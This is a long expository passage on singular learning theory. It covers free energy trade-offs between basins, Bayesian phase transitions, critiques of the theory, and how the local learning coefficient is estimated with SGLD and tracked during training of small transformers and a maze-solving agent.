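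The formula also needs λ/n to be small. For the image classifier with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, the regular value of λ would give an excess loss of 16.5, although guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The formula would give an excess loss of 0.1 if λ were about 5,000, or 0.3% of the number of weights.

### Two competing basins

In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, describes a landscape with several local minima at different heights. Near each minimum, the loss is a sum of squares, and λ is half the number of squares, which varies between minima. Suppose a simple basin has 40 squares, so λ = 20, and an accurate basin has 120, so λ = 60, but the loss at the bottom of the simple basin is 0.01 higher. Ignoring constants, the simple basin has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n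 is less than 40 log n.

| Examples, n | Cost of the higher loss, 0.01n | Cost of the higher λ, 40 log n | Basin with more posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | simple |
| 40,000 | 400 | 424 | simple |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | about equal |
| 45,000 | 450 | 429 | accurate |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | accurate |

The free energy penalty for extra loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for extra complexity grows only logarithmically, so the accurate basin eventually has the lower free energy. The switch is abrupt because the difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are about 20 billion to one for the simple basin at 40,000 examples and about 2 billion to one for the accurate basin at 45,000. The simple basin's share of the probability falls from 99% to 1% over about 1,000 examples.

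The constants can shift the crossing point substantially. If the accurate basin were twice as wide in each of its 120 directions, with λ unchanged, the crossing point would be about 33,300 examples instead of 42,600.

The posterior doesn't always favour the basin that predicts better. By the λ/n formula, the simple basin's expected loss is 0.01 + 20/n above the accurate basin's L, and the accurate basin's is 60/n above it. The accurate basin therefore predicts better beyond 4,000 examples, but the posterior favours the simple one until 42,600. The free energy adds up the losses on every example, so the accurate basin needs many more examples to make up for its poor early predictions. Watanabe likewise notes that the model with the lowest free energy need not be the one with the lowest expected loss.

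### A phase transition in the number of examples

Researchers call this switch a phase transition because it resembles the freezing of water. Whether water is liquid or solid depends on a balance between energy and disorder, and its state changes abruptly at a threshold temperature. In Bayesian learning, loss corresponds to energy, the volume of near-optimal weights to disorder, and the number of examples to the inverse of temperature. Murfet classifies the switch as what physicists call a first-order transition.

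Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observed such a transition in a network with 18 weights. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and tries to reconstruct all six. It represents inputs as directions in the plane, which in its main solutions point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution leaves out one input and has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. The hexagon solution represents all six and has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The 1.5 difference in λ comes from three weights that are free in the pentagon and fixed in the hexagon.

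The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. The researchers drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the formula can work with small datasets, at least for a very small network.

A change over training time is different from a Bayesian transition. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, so n doesn't change, and SGD moves a single setting of the weights through the landscape as it revisits the same examples. A Bayesian transition is a difference between two learners with datasets of different sizes, which put most of their probability in different places without any weights moving.

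Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Training paused near known polygon solutions and generally moved on to ones with lower loss and higher estimated λ, much as the posterior does when n grows. But no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. The researchers suggest that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that some Bayesian transitions never occur in training because the two regions are far apart or separated by high loss. They couldn't determine whether two of the transitions they saw have a counterpart.

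Another problem in comparing the two kinds of transition is that training often pauses at saddle points, where the loss can still fall in some directions, but λ is defined only at minima. Levine lists finding the right version of λ for saddles as an open problem. Training can also move towards lower λ. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy, as such a move at fixed n. They treat which basin the posterior favours and when SGD gets there as separate questions.

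### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

SGD has no explicit prior and doesn't average over weights. The theory can predict where SGD ends up only if SGD reaches different regions with roughly the probabilities the posterior assigns them. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that carrying predictions over from Bayesian learning to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step".

The argument that SGD behaves like posterior sampling starts from Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent behind SGLD. If the noise has the right strength and is the same in every direction and at every point, a long enough run visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. SGD's steps are also noisy, because its batches are random. If this noise had the same variance s² per example in every direction and at every point, SGD with a small step size η and batch size B would settle into a distribution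 proportional to exp(−NL), where N = 2B/(ηs²). This has the form of a posterior after N examples.

So even in this ideal case, the step size and batch size set the balance between loss and λ, and dataset size doesn't affect it directly. In the two-basin example, a run with N = 30,000 would favour the simple basin. Halving the step size would raise N to 60,000 and favour the accurate one. Cullen and colleagues rely on an approximation of this kind. Levine cites work that derives SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule.

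Real training may be far too short to match this ideal. The time a Langevin sampler needs to cross a barrier grows roughly as exp(N × height), where the height is the extra loss at the lowest crossing point. With N = 42,600, even a barrier of 0.001 multiplies the crossing time by about 3 × 10¹⁸. SGD can therefore stay in whichever basin it enters first, even if another has a much larger posterior weight.

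The noise in SGD also differs between directions, as the two-weight network shows. Suppose the network trains on many noisy examples whose best fit is ab = 2. For any batch, the slope is gb along a and ga along b, where g depends on the batch. The resulting step is at right angles to the valley floor, so batch noise never pushes the weights directly along the degenerate direction, whereas Langevin noise does. SGD still drifts along the valley because its steps have finite length. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², which brings a and b closer to equal size. With a step size η of 0.01 and g² averaging 1, the difference between a² and b² halves in about 6,900 steps.

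SGD therefore gathers at the balanced point, (1.41, 1.41), while a Langevin sampler keeps spreading along the valley. The balanced point is also the flattest part of the valley floor, so the noise does push SGD towards flatness here. But λ is the same everywhere along the floor, so it can't explain the drift.

Some experiments suggest that SGD responds to λ. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They estimated how each training example affected the λ of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise the λ of one of them. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the share of networks that learned each algorithm. But reweighting also changes the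 slope of the loss at every training step, so λ may not be the cause. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

### Does the theory explain why networks generalise?

According to the published summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, singular learning theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Skalse (2023) disputes this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He objects that the theorems hold for any singular model that meets their conditions, including models that would generalise badly from small datasets. The theorems don't guarantee that solutions with low λ are simple functions. He isn't much concerned about the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, since he considers the two similar in practice.

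His example is a polynomial model with 15 weights. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. By the volume law, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can learn, because each of the five coefficients adds ½ whether its correct value is zero or not. This contradicts his argument that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions because more directions leave it unchanged.

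A better illustration of his point is a smaller model that has two weights, u and v, and predicts u² + vx⁴. If the correct function is the constant 1, the loss near u = 1 and v = 0 behaves like (u − 1)² + v², so λ = 1. If the correct function is x⁴, the loss near u = 0 and v = 1 behaves like u⁴ + (v − 1)², so λ = ¼ + ½ = ¾. The model therefore has a lower λ for x⁴ than for a constant, although most people would call the constant simpler.

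In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet accepts that such models exist. Skalse has in mind something like Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function and hardly depends on the model. λ is the number of bits added each time the tolerance is halved, so it does depend on the model. Murfet adds that the overall size of a flat region affects only the constant in the free energy.

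Murfet then separates two questions. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He concedes that the theory is far from answering this, and says it reduces the question to why λ and a related quantity, the singular fluctuation, are low for such networks and data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

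Skalse also calls the λ/n result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it implies good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model. He argues that the theory leaves out this prior and the way weights map to functions. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objects that λ depends on the prior, the map and the true distribution. Forré is right about the definition, but the theorems take λ as given, and someone still has to show that it is low for a real network and dataset.

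One commenter suggested that if a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and a network with four is learning from them, the spare neuron lowers λ, so large networks would more easily learn whatever small networks can produce. Skalse replied that this amounts to assuming that the bias of neural networks matches the world. The argument does assume that small networks describe real data well, but that assumption is more specific than "networks generalise because their bias is good", and researchers can test it.

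Skalse prefers an explanation that doesn't use λ. He argues that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. He expects low λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks too, but thinks that assuming this makes the rest of the theory unnecessary. He and Murfet agree that the theory may be more useful for understanding abrupt changes during learning.

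### Do the asymptotics apply?

Skalse's other main objection is that the theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees that a wide range of learners generalise. The λ/n formula adds to that guarantee by giving the rate at which the error falls. Murfet replies that only experiments can show how much data the formula needs. He points to the toy network with polygon solutions, where it worked with several hundred examples, and leaves open whether it works for large language models.

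Part of the argument holds without taking any limit. Ege Erdil's *My impression of singular learning theory* treats the weights as floating-point numbers, so there are finitely many possible settings. We can then count the settings that produce each function, and a function with more settings gets more of the posterior if the prior is uniform. The continuous theory also describes where the near-optimal settings cluster. For the loss w₁²w₂², every point on either axis has zero loss, but the near-optimal settings are densest near the origin. All the points on the axes compute the same function, so where the settings cluster may matter little for generalisation.

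In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob makes a more technical case against the asymptotics. He accepts the theorems but notes that they fix the number of weights while the number of examples, n, grows. In the worst case, the formula might hold only once n is exponential in some power of the number of weights, which is very large in real networks. He adds that worst cases often don't arise in practice, but gives two examples where he thinks the theory does fail.

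Mean-field theory, a different approximation, describes the posterior well for a network that learns addition modulo a prime number. It treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a fixed distribution. In this approximation, the main term of the free energy comes from the spread of that distribution over many neurons, not from a basin around a singularity. The coefficient corresponding to λ is irrational, whereas λ must be rational.

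The other example is a product of two matrices trained to match a third. The singular values of the target matrix measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions, and the theory gives a low λ when many of them are exactly zero. Vaintrob says that in trained networks most singular values follow a power law, with the i-th one proportional to i to the power −0.3 to −0.5. With an exponent of −0.4, the 100th value is 0.16 of the first and the 1,000th is 0.06, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. With n examples, values well below about 1/√n hardly matter. As n grows, more of them matter, so the effective λ keeps rising instead of settling. Vaintrob reports that even the theory's growth rate for the free energy is wrong here, though he doesn't write out the calculation.

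He still values many of the experiments done under the theory's name. He thinks they measure thermodynamic quantities, such as how much the average loss rises when weights fluctuate around a solution, and that these quantities can be informative about a network whether or not a singularity explains them. This seems the safest way to read estimates of λ for large networks, and it means any link between those estimates and generalisation needs separate evidence.

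## How is the local learning coefficient estimated, and how reliable are the estimates?

Exact formulas for λ cover only simple networks, so for all others researchers estimate it with a perturbation experiment. They sample many weight settings near the trained one, measure how much the loss rises on average, and multiply by a constant. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

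Here w* is the trained setting, Lₙ is the training loss on n examples, and w ranges over the samples. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss, and its standard value is 1/log n. With 50,000 examples, log n is 10.82, so nβ is about 4,620. An average rise in loss of 0.02 then gives an estimate of about 92.

### Why a rise in loss measures λ

The samples come from a modified posterior, in which the probability of weights w is proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2). The second factor keeps the samples near the trained weights w*, and a larger γ keeps them closer.

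Ignoring the tether for now, let K be the excess loss at a sample, meaning the loss there minus the loss at w*. By the volume law with multiplicity 1, the volume of weights with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ, so the density of volume at K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by exp(−nβK) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers λ.

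In a quadratic bowl, every direction contributes ½ to the estimate, however steep it is. The samples spread widely in shallow directions and narrowly in steep ones, which exactly offsets the difference in steepness.

The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe. At this temperature, the average of nLₙ(w) is about nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, which matches the free energy to leading order. He also proved that any fixed multiple of 1/log n gives a valid estimator as n grows.

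Adding Gaussian noise of the same width σ to every weight measures the total curvature of the loss rather than the local learning coefficient. The average rise in loss is about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, so a few steep directions can dominate it. In the two-weight network with correct output 2, noise of width 0.1 raises the loss by 0.040 at (1.41, 1.41) and by 0.163 at the equivalent setting (4, 0.5). Posterior samples spread along the valley and move only slightly up its sides, so at a small enough tolerance they give an estimate of ½ at both points. Lau and colleagues note that some older measures of flatness have the same form as their estimator but use Gaussian noise, which poorly approximates the posterior of a singular model.

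### Drawing the samples with SGLD

Nobody can draw exact samples from this posterior for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate them with SGLD, which works as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and multiply it by −nβ. This gives a force that points downhill.
3. Add the pull of the tether, γ(w* − w).
4. Move the weights by η/2 times the sum of the two forces, where η is the step size. Then add independent Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.
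5. Record the loss on the batch, and repeat from step 2 for thousands of steps.
6. Discard the early steps, known as the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The noise pushes the weights in all directions, and the gradient pushes them back wherever the loss has risen. Without the gradient, the procedure would just add Gaussian noise and pull the weights weakly back towards their starting values. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

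For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 2,048 images and γ = 1. They ran 3,000 steps and kept only the last 300. The noise moves each weight by about 0.00045 per step. Over the whole run, a weight that has no effect on the loss drifts by about 0.024, whereas the tether alone would allow it to move about 1 from its starting value. In flat directions, the length of the run therefore limits movement far more than the tether does, so the sampler covers only a small part of the region that the formula describes.

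### Calibration on deep linear networks

The main test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, because their λ is known exactly. Lau and colleagues ran 545 experiments on randomly generated networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The largest class allowed up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000. For each network, they chose a set of weights, used it to generate data, and started SGLD from those same weights. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely in every size class.

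The estimates remained accurate when the test was repeated at solutions found by SGD. This was a useful check because, in practice, the same training data is used to find w* and to measure the loss around it.

The agreement is impressive over such a range of sizes, but it is limited as evidence about other networks for three reasons. Each estimate was compared with the lowest λ of any optimal solution, which is only a lower bound on λ for the randomly chosen solution being tested. Lau and colleagues also tuned the sampler separately for each size class, following advice they had drawn largely from deep linear networks. Finally, deep linear networks are only mildly singular, so the test includes no case like w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is below half the codimension.

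Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to λ when a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights replaces the sharp boundary of a ball, but they haven't proved it. The sampler, SGLD, also lacks a guarantee, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local*. The usual proofs that SGLD converges to the posterior require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails for two or more layers.

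SGLD with finite steps can diverge on such a loss. On w⁴, for example, the gradient far from the minimum is so steep that a step overshoots the minimum and lands even farther away, and the next step is longer still. In practice, SGLD gives useful estimates when it starts at a solution and takes small steps, but no theorem explains why.

### A benchmark with exact values

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter test, in which they know the exact λ of each solution, not just a lower bound. They start from simple matrices of zeros and ones whose product is the correct function. They then hide this structure with random changes of basis between the layers, which leave λ unchanged. "Special" solutions are the most degenerate ones a network has, and "generic" solutions are usually less degenerate.

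One study compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt their steps to the size of recent gradients, while SGHMC and SGNHT use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On networks with up to about 10,000 weights, the estimation errors depended on both the sampler and the kind of solution.

| Sampler | Special solutions | Generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
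| SGLD | underestimates λ | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | mild overestimates | systematic overestimates |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | fairly accurate, more scatter | accurate, less scatter |

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Larger steps didn't correct SGLD's underestimates and made more runs fail numerically. These errors would distort a comparison between a special and a generic solution of the same problem. SGLD underestimates the lower λ, and the adaptive samplers mostly overestimate the higher λ. In both cases the order would usually be correct, but the gap would look larger than it is.

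For larger networks, with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, computing the exact λ of generic solutions takes too long, so the benchmark covers only special ones. The adaptive samplers, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, did best on these, staying accurate over a wider range of step sizes. All five samplers reached an average error of zero at some step size, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because an error that changes from negative to positive as the steps grow has to cross zero somewhere. Many SGLD runs were already failing at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero.

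The benchmark also measured how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly by λ. The adaptive samplers again did better on the larger networks, and they ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to estimate λ accurately. RMSPropSGLD's failures are also obvious, because when its steps are too large, the recorded loss spikes and the estimate can exceed d/2, the upper bound on λ. By contrast, SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong values in a small language model.

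### How the settings change the answer

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. The estimate is too low if the step size is so small that the sampler doesn't have time to spread out, and too high if it is so large that each step overshoots. Both errors can be seen in a single direction with a quadratic loss, which should contribute 0.5 to the estimate whatever its curvature. The table gives this direction's contribution at the end of a run with the CIFAR-10 settings above, assuming exact gradients and ignoring the weak tether.

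| Curvature of the direction | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 4,000 | 6.6 |
| above about 4,330 | grows without limit |

One step size therefore works tolerably for curvatures that differ by a factor of about a thousand. If a network's curvatures vary more than that, the sampler will barely explore some directions or will be unstable in others, which is a good reason to adapt the step size to each weight. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured the overshooting bias directly. Five runs on the loss u² averaged 0.528, compared with the 0.526 that the formula predicts for the step size used and the unbiased value of 0.5.

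Lau and colleagues plot the recorded loss to detect steps that are too small or runs that are too short. The loss should rise from its starting value and then flatten completely, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. For the deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of each run. To detect steps that are too large, they compute the probability of accepting each proposed step, a check borrowed from older sampling methods. They recommend an average probability of 0.9 to 0.95. Lower values indicate numerical error, which smaller steps reduce.

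The tether's strength, γ, also requires a compromise. If the tether is too weak, the sampler can move to a region with lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the samples reflect the tether instead of the landscape. Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, but the estimate can change noticeably even within that range. For the loss w₁²w₂², where λ is ½, Cai derives the exact estimate that a perfect sampler would give with a tether centred on the origin. At nβ = 10,000, it is 0.41 for γ = 1, 0.35 for γ = 10 and 0.18 for γ = 100. Weakening the tether brings the estimate closer to ½ only slowly, because the shortfall is roughly one divided by a logarithm.

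Researchers also change the temperature, because SGLD often behaves better at values of β other than the usual 1/log n. In their study of grokking, Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30, whereas the usual value for their standard dataset of about 1,120 training examples would be about 160. A lower nβ lets the samples reach higher losses, so the estimate describes the landscape at a coarser scale. Estimates at different temperatures can therefore differ even if the sampling is perfect.

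### Estimates during training, and a variant based on variance

The estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum, but researchers often apply it to networks that are still training. If the loss still slopes at w*, the sampler moves downhill, and the average loss of its samples can fall below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative. Cai shows that for an exactly linear loss with slope g, the estimate would be −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 4,620 and γ = 1, a slope of only 0.01 would give about −2,100 if the sampler ran long enough. Cai's small classifiers of handwritten digits gave an average estimate of −3,161 after one pass through the training data, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative.

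Measuring how much the loss varies between samples avoids the need to choose a reference value for the loss at w*. The variance of the gamma distribution above is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. Toru Imai proposed an estimator of this kind in 2019. It is very sensitive to random differences between batches of examples, because the factor (nβ)² magnifies them.

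Cai's variant removes this batch noise. It measures the loss on several independent batches at each set of sampled weights. These losses differ only because the batches contain different examples, so Cai uses their spread to estimate how much batch noise adds to the variance, then subtracts that amount. On the loss u² with artificial noise, where the true λ is 0.5, the variance gave 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it. The step size alone should raise the result to 0.55, so the correction removes most of the error but not the sampler's own bias. It also doesn't remove the effect of a slope, which adds (nβ)²g²/γ to the variance estimate and subtracts the same amount from the ordinary one.

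In all five digit classifiers, the uncorrected variance estimate fell between the 40th and 100th passes through the data, while the corrected one rose. Batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate at the 40th pass and 59.2% at the 100th, so the decline in noise had hidden the rise. But the rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the variation that a linear slope could explain, so it may not reflect a change in λ.

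### Why comparisons are safer than absolute values

Two estimators that should agree at a minimum of the loss can give quite different values. For Cai's digit classifiers at the end of training, the estimate from the rise in loss averaged 373, while the estimate from the corrected variance averaged 228. The exact value is unknown, so it is unclear which estimate is closer, and the weights may not have been at a minimum.

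Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates made with the same settings. Lau and colleagues do this for their image classifiers, whose true λ is unknown. Cullen and colleagues keep the sampler fixed across all runs and interpret its values only "up to an estimator-dependent scale". For one of their networks, with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formula for typical solutions gives λ of about 80,900. With nβ = 30, the average loss would have to rise by about 2,700 to produce that estimate, although a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 1 per example. They still found that the estimate grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, as the formula predicts.

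Using the same settings for two networks cancels an error in the comparison only if the error affects both estimates equally. The same step size can be too small for one network and too large for another, or become unsuitable as the curvature changes during training. Lau and colleagues found that the acceptance probability varied considerably between deep linear networks of similar size with the same settings. A difference between two estimates is more convincing if both runs reach a plateau and the difference keeps its sign when the researcher changes the step size, the tether and the temperature.

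### Patterns too rare to affect the estimate

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate would miss some of what a network has learned, because very rare patterns barely affect the average loss. Suppose a language model uses some pattern for one word in a million, and losing it would add 5 to the loss on that word. The average loss would rise by 0.000005. With nβ = 4,620, this makes a weight setting only about 2% less probable under the posterior, so the samples include many settings that have lost the pattern, and the pattern hardly affects the estimate. If nβ were a thousand times larger, losing the pattern would make a setting about 10 billion times less probable.

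*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) develops this idea for models that predict text. It treats the probabilities of all continuations given all contexts as a table and splits this table into a sum of patterns, or modes, each with its own strength. In a large collection of text, one strong mode is that "to" follows phrases such as "in order" and "in response". If one word always follows another and appears nowhere else, the strength of that mode is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair with a frequency of one in a million has a strength of 0.001.

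They then remove the weak modes from the data and imagine two SGLD runs with identical noise, one on the real data and one on the simplified data. If removing the weak modes hardly changes the gradient anywhere the sampler goes, the two runs stay close together. If it also hardly changes the loss there, the runs give similar estimates. The estimate therefore describes the landscape of the simplified data, and the temperature controls the resolution. This could explain why researchers get stable estimates for language models that haven't reached a minimum of the population loss. Such a model may still have rare patterns to learn, yet be close to a minimum for the simplified data.

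The proof covers fewer cases than the idea suggests. Chen and Murfet assume that the network's gradients are insensitive to the weak modes, which they support with the informal argument that a network can't learn fine distinctions before coarse ones. Their bound on the distance between the two runs also requires nβM to be smaller than γ, where M is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change and so is at least as large as the steepest curvature. With nβ = 4,620 and γ = 1, no direction could have a curvature above about 0.0002. The tether would then outweigh the loss in every direction, which Lau and colleagues advise against. For the settings researchers normally use, the claim rests on the simpler argument about average loss, which doesn't establish exactly how rare a pattern must be before the estimate misses it.

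## Does the local learning coefficient track what a network has learned?

Researchers have followed the estimated coefficient through the training of image classifiers, small transformers and a maze-solving agent, and it often changes when the network's behaviour does. This doesn't show that the coefficient explains the behaviour, because the loss, the size of the weights and the ordinary curvature of the landscape also change during training, and any of them might match the behaviour equally well. An experiment is more convincing if it also measures these simpler quantities, or if the researchers predicted the result.

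### Training settings that lower the estimate

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied one training setting at a time. They tried learning rates (the step size of SGD) from 0.005 to 0.2, batches of 16 to 1,024 images, and momentum from 0 to 0.9, with five runs for each value. Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. In most runs the training loss fell to about zero, so it couldn't be used to distinguish the networks, but the estimates still differed between them even though they were computed only from training images.

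The pattern for learning rate and batch size held in repeat runs with a momentum of 0.9. A penalty on large weights also lowered the estimate. The loss used for sampling did not include this penalty, so the lower values reflect where training ended up, not a change in the landscape being measured.

In one of their smaller experiments, they compared SGD with entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find regions of low free energy, which they therefore expected to reach solutions with lower λ. They trained a network with 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits 80 times with each method. Entropy-SGD did give lower estimates, though both methods gave values of around 1,000. The result is reassuring but not surprising, because entropy-SGD minimises almost the same quantity that the estimator measures.

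Ordinary flatness could also explain the ResNet18 results. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature in some direction exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step would land farther from the minimum than it started. The limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 for a rate of 0.2, so a higher rate rules out more of the sharp minima. With the settings used here, the sampler also underestimates the contribution of directions with low curvature, so a flatter network could get a lower estimate even if its λ were the same. Lau and colleagues plotted the estimate beside training loss and test accuracy, but not beside a measure of curvature, so the results fit both explanations.

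### Tasks of adjustable difficulty

A more controlled approach is to make the task harder in known steps and see whether the estimate changes as theory predicts. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, did this with linear networks that have 100 inputs, r hidden neurons and 100 outputs. The theoretical λ is r(200 − r)/2, which gives a curve when plotted against r. Half the number of weights is 100r, so a measure that only counted weights would give a straight line. At r = 100 the two values are 5,000 and 10,000. The estimates followed a curve of the theoretical form, with coefficients 13% and 14% below the theoretical ones.

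The same study reports that the estimate for autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, rises almost perfectly in line with the number of independent dimensions in the data. This is weaker evidence, because the estimate could have risen with the size of the network instead. The narrowest layer had one unit for each dimension of the data, so each extra dimension also added 256 weights.

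Lakkapragada also mentions a case where two models were fitted to a sine-based function. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated λ than a linear model, built from sines and cosines, that generalised. A lower λ is therefore not a sign of better generalisation when the architectures differ.

### Stages in small language models

Jesse Hoogland and others tracked the estimate during the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. The model is a transformer with two layers and eight attention heads in each layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. According to Cullen and colleagues, changes in the estimate corresponded to emerging language abilities and helped show when certain circuits began to form.

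The best-known of these is the induction circuit, which continues a phrase that has appeared before. After "the cat … the", it predicts "cat". Heads in the first layer record which word came before each word, and heads in the second layer use this record to find the word that followed the earlier "the" and copy it.

An estimate for the whole network can't show which part changed, so George Wang and others estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head. They let the sampler move only that head's weights and kept the rest at their trained values. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) write in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that this method detected heads taking on different roles during training.

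These partial coefficients don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network. In the two-weight network with correct output 2, moving either weight alone gives a coefficient of ½, and so does moving both. If the correct output is 0 and both weights are 0, moving either one alone never changes the loss, so each partial coefficient is 0, but the whole network has λ = ½. A head's coefficient therefore shows how tightly the rest of the network constrains it, and may change because another part of the network changed.

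### A general method that appears and then fades

Some transformers learn a method that works on new problems and later replace it with one that works only on the training problems. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used λ to explain an example that other researchers had found. Each training sequence has 16 pairs of inputs and outputs. A hidden rule of eight numbers, drawn from a fixed list of M rules, produces each output from its input, with some noise. The network has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

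One way to solve the task is ridge regression, which fits a new rule to the pairs seen so far and works for any rule. The other is to memorise the M rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training sequences but fails on other rules.

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on different numbers of rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network switched to memorising. With 362 or more rules, the loss reached the level of ridge regression and stayed there.

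They explain this by the same trade-off between loss and λ as in the example of the two competing basins, with training time in place of the number of examples. A longer list has more to memorise, so the λ of the memorising solution should rise with M while its advantage in loss shrinks. Training should go straight to memorising if that solution's λ is below that of ridge regression, and should pass through ridge regression first if its λ is higher but it still has a clear advantage in loss.

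They then estimated λ for the finished networks. The estimate for memorising networks rose with M and crossed the level for ridge regression at about the list length where the temporary ridge solution began to appear. This is a good result because the method did not force the crossing to happen there.

But the estimates stopped rising once the list had more than 32 rules. Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that these networks may have memorised the rules only approximately. Bayesian theory also implies that networks should eventually memorise any finite list, yet those trained on long lists kept using ridge regression. All the estimates come from the end of training, so they don't measure λ while a network is passing through the ridge solution.

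### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Training aims to minimise regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible. Elliott and colleagues proved a version of the free energy formula with regret in place of loss. The formula requires that no possible sequence of moves earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting position, which holds when moves have predictable results. They used the formula to predict that regret would fall in sudden drops during training and that λ would rise at each drop.

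They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They estimated λ for 25 networks, which went through three phases.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
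| 2 | heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimate rose rapidly at each transition, as predicted. Many other quantities also grow as an agent improves, so higher values in later phases are not strong evidence by themselves. The timing is better evidence, since a quantity that grew steadily would not jump when the regret dropped. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the networks skipped the second phase.

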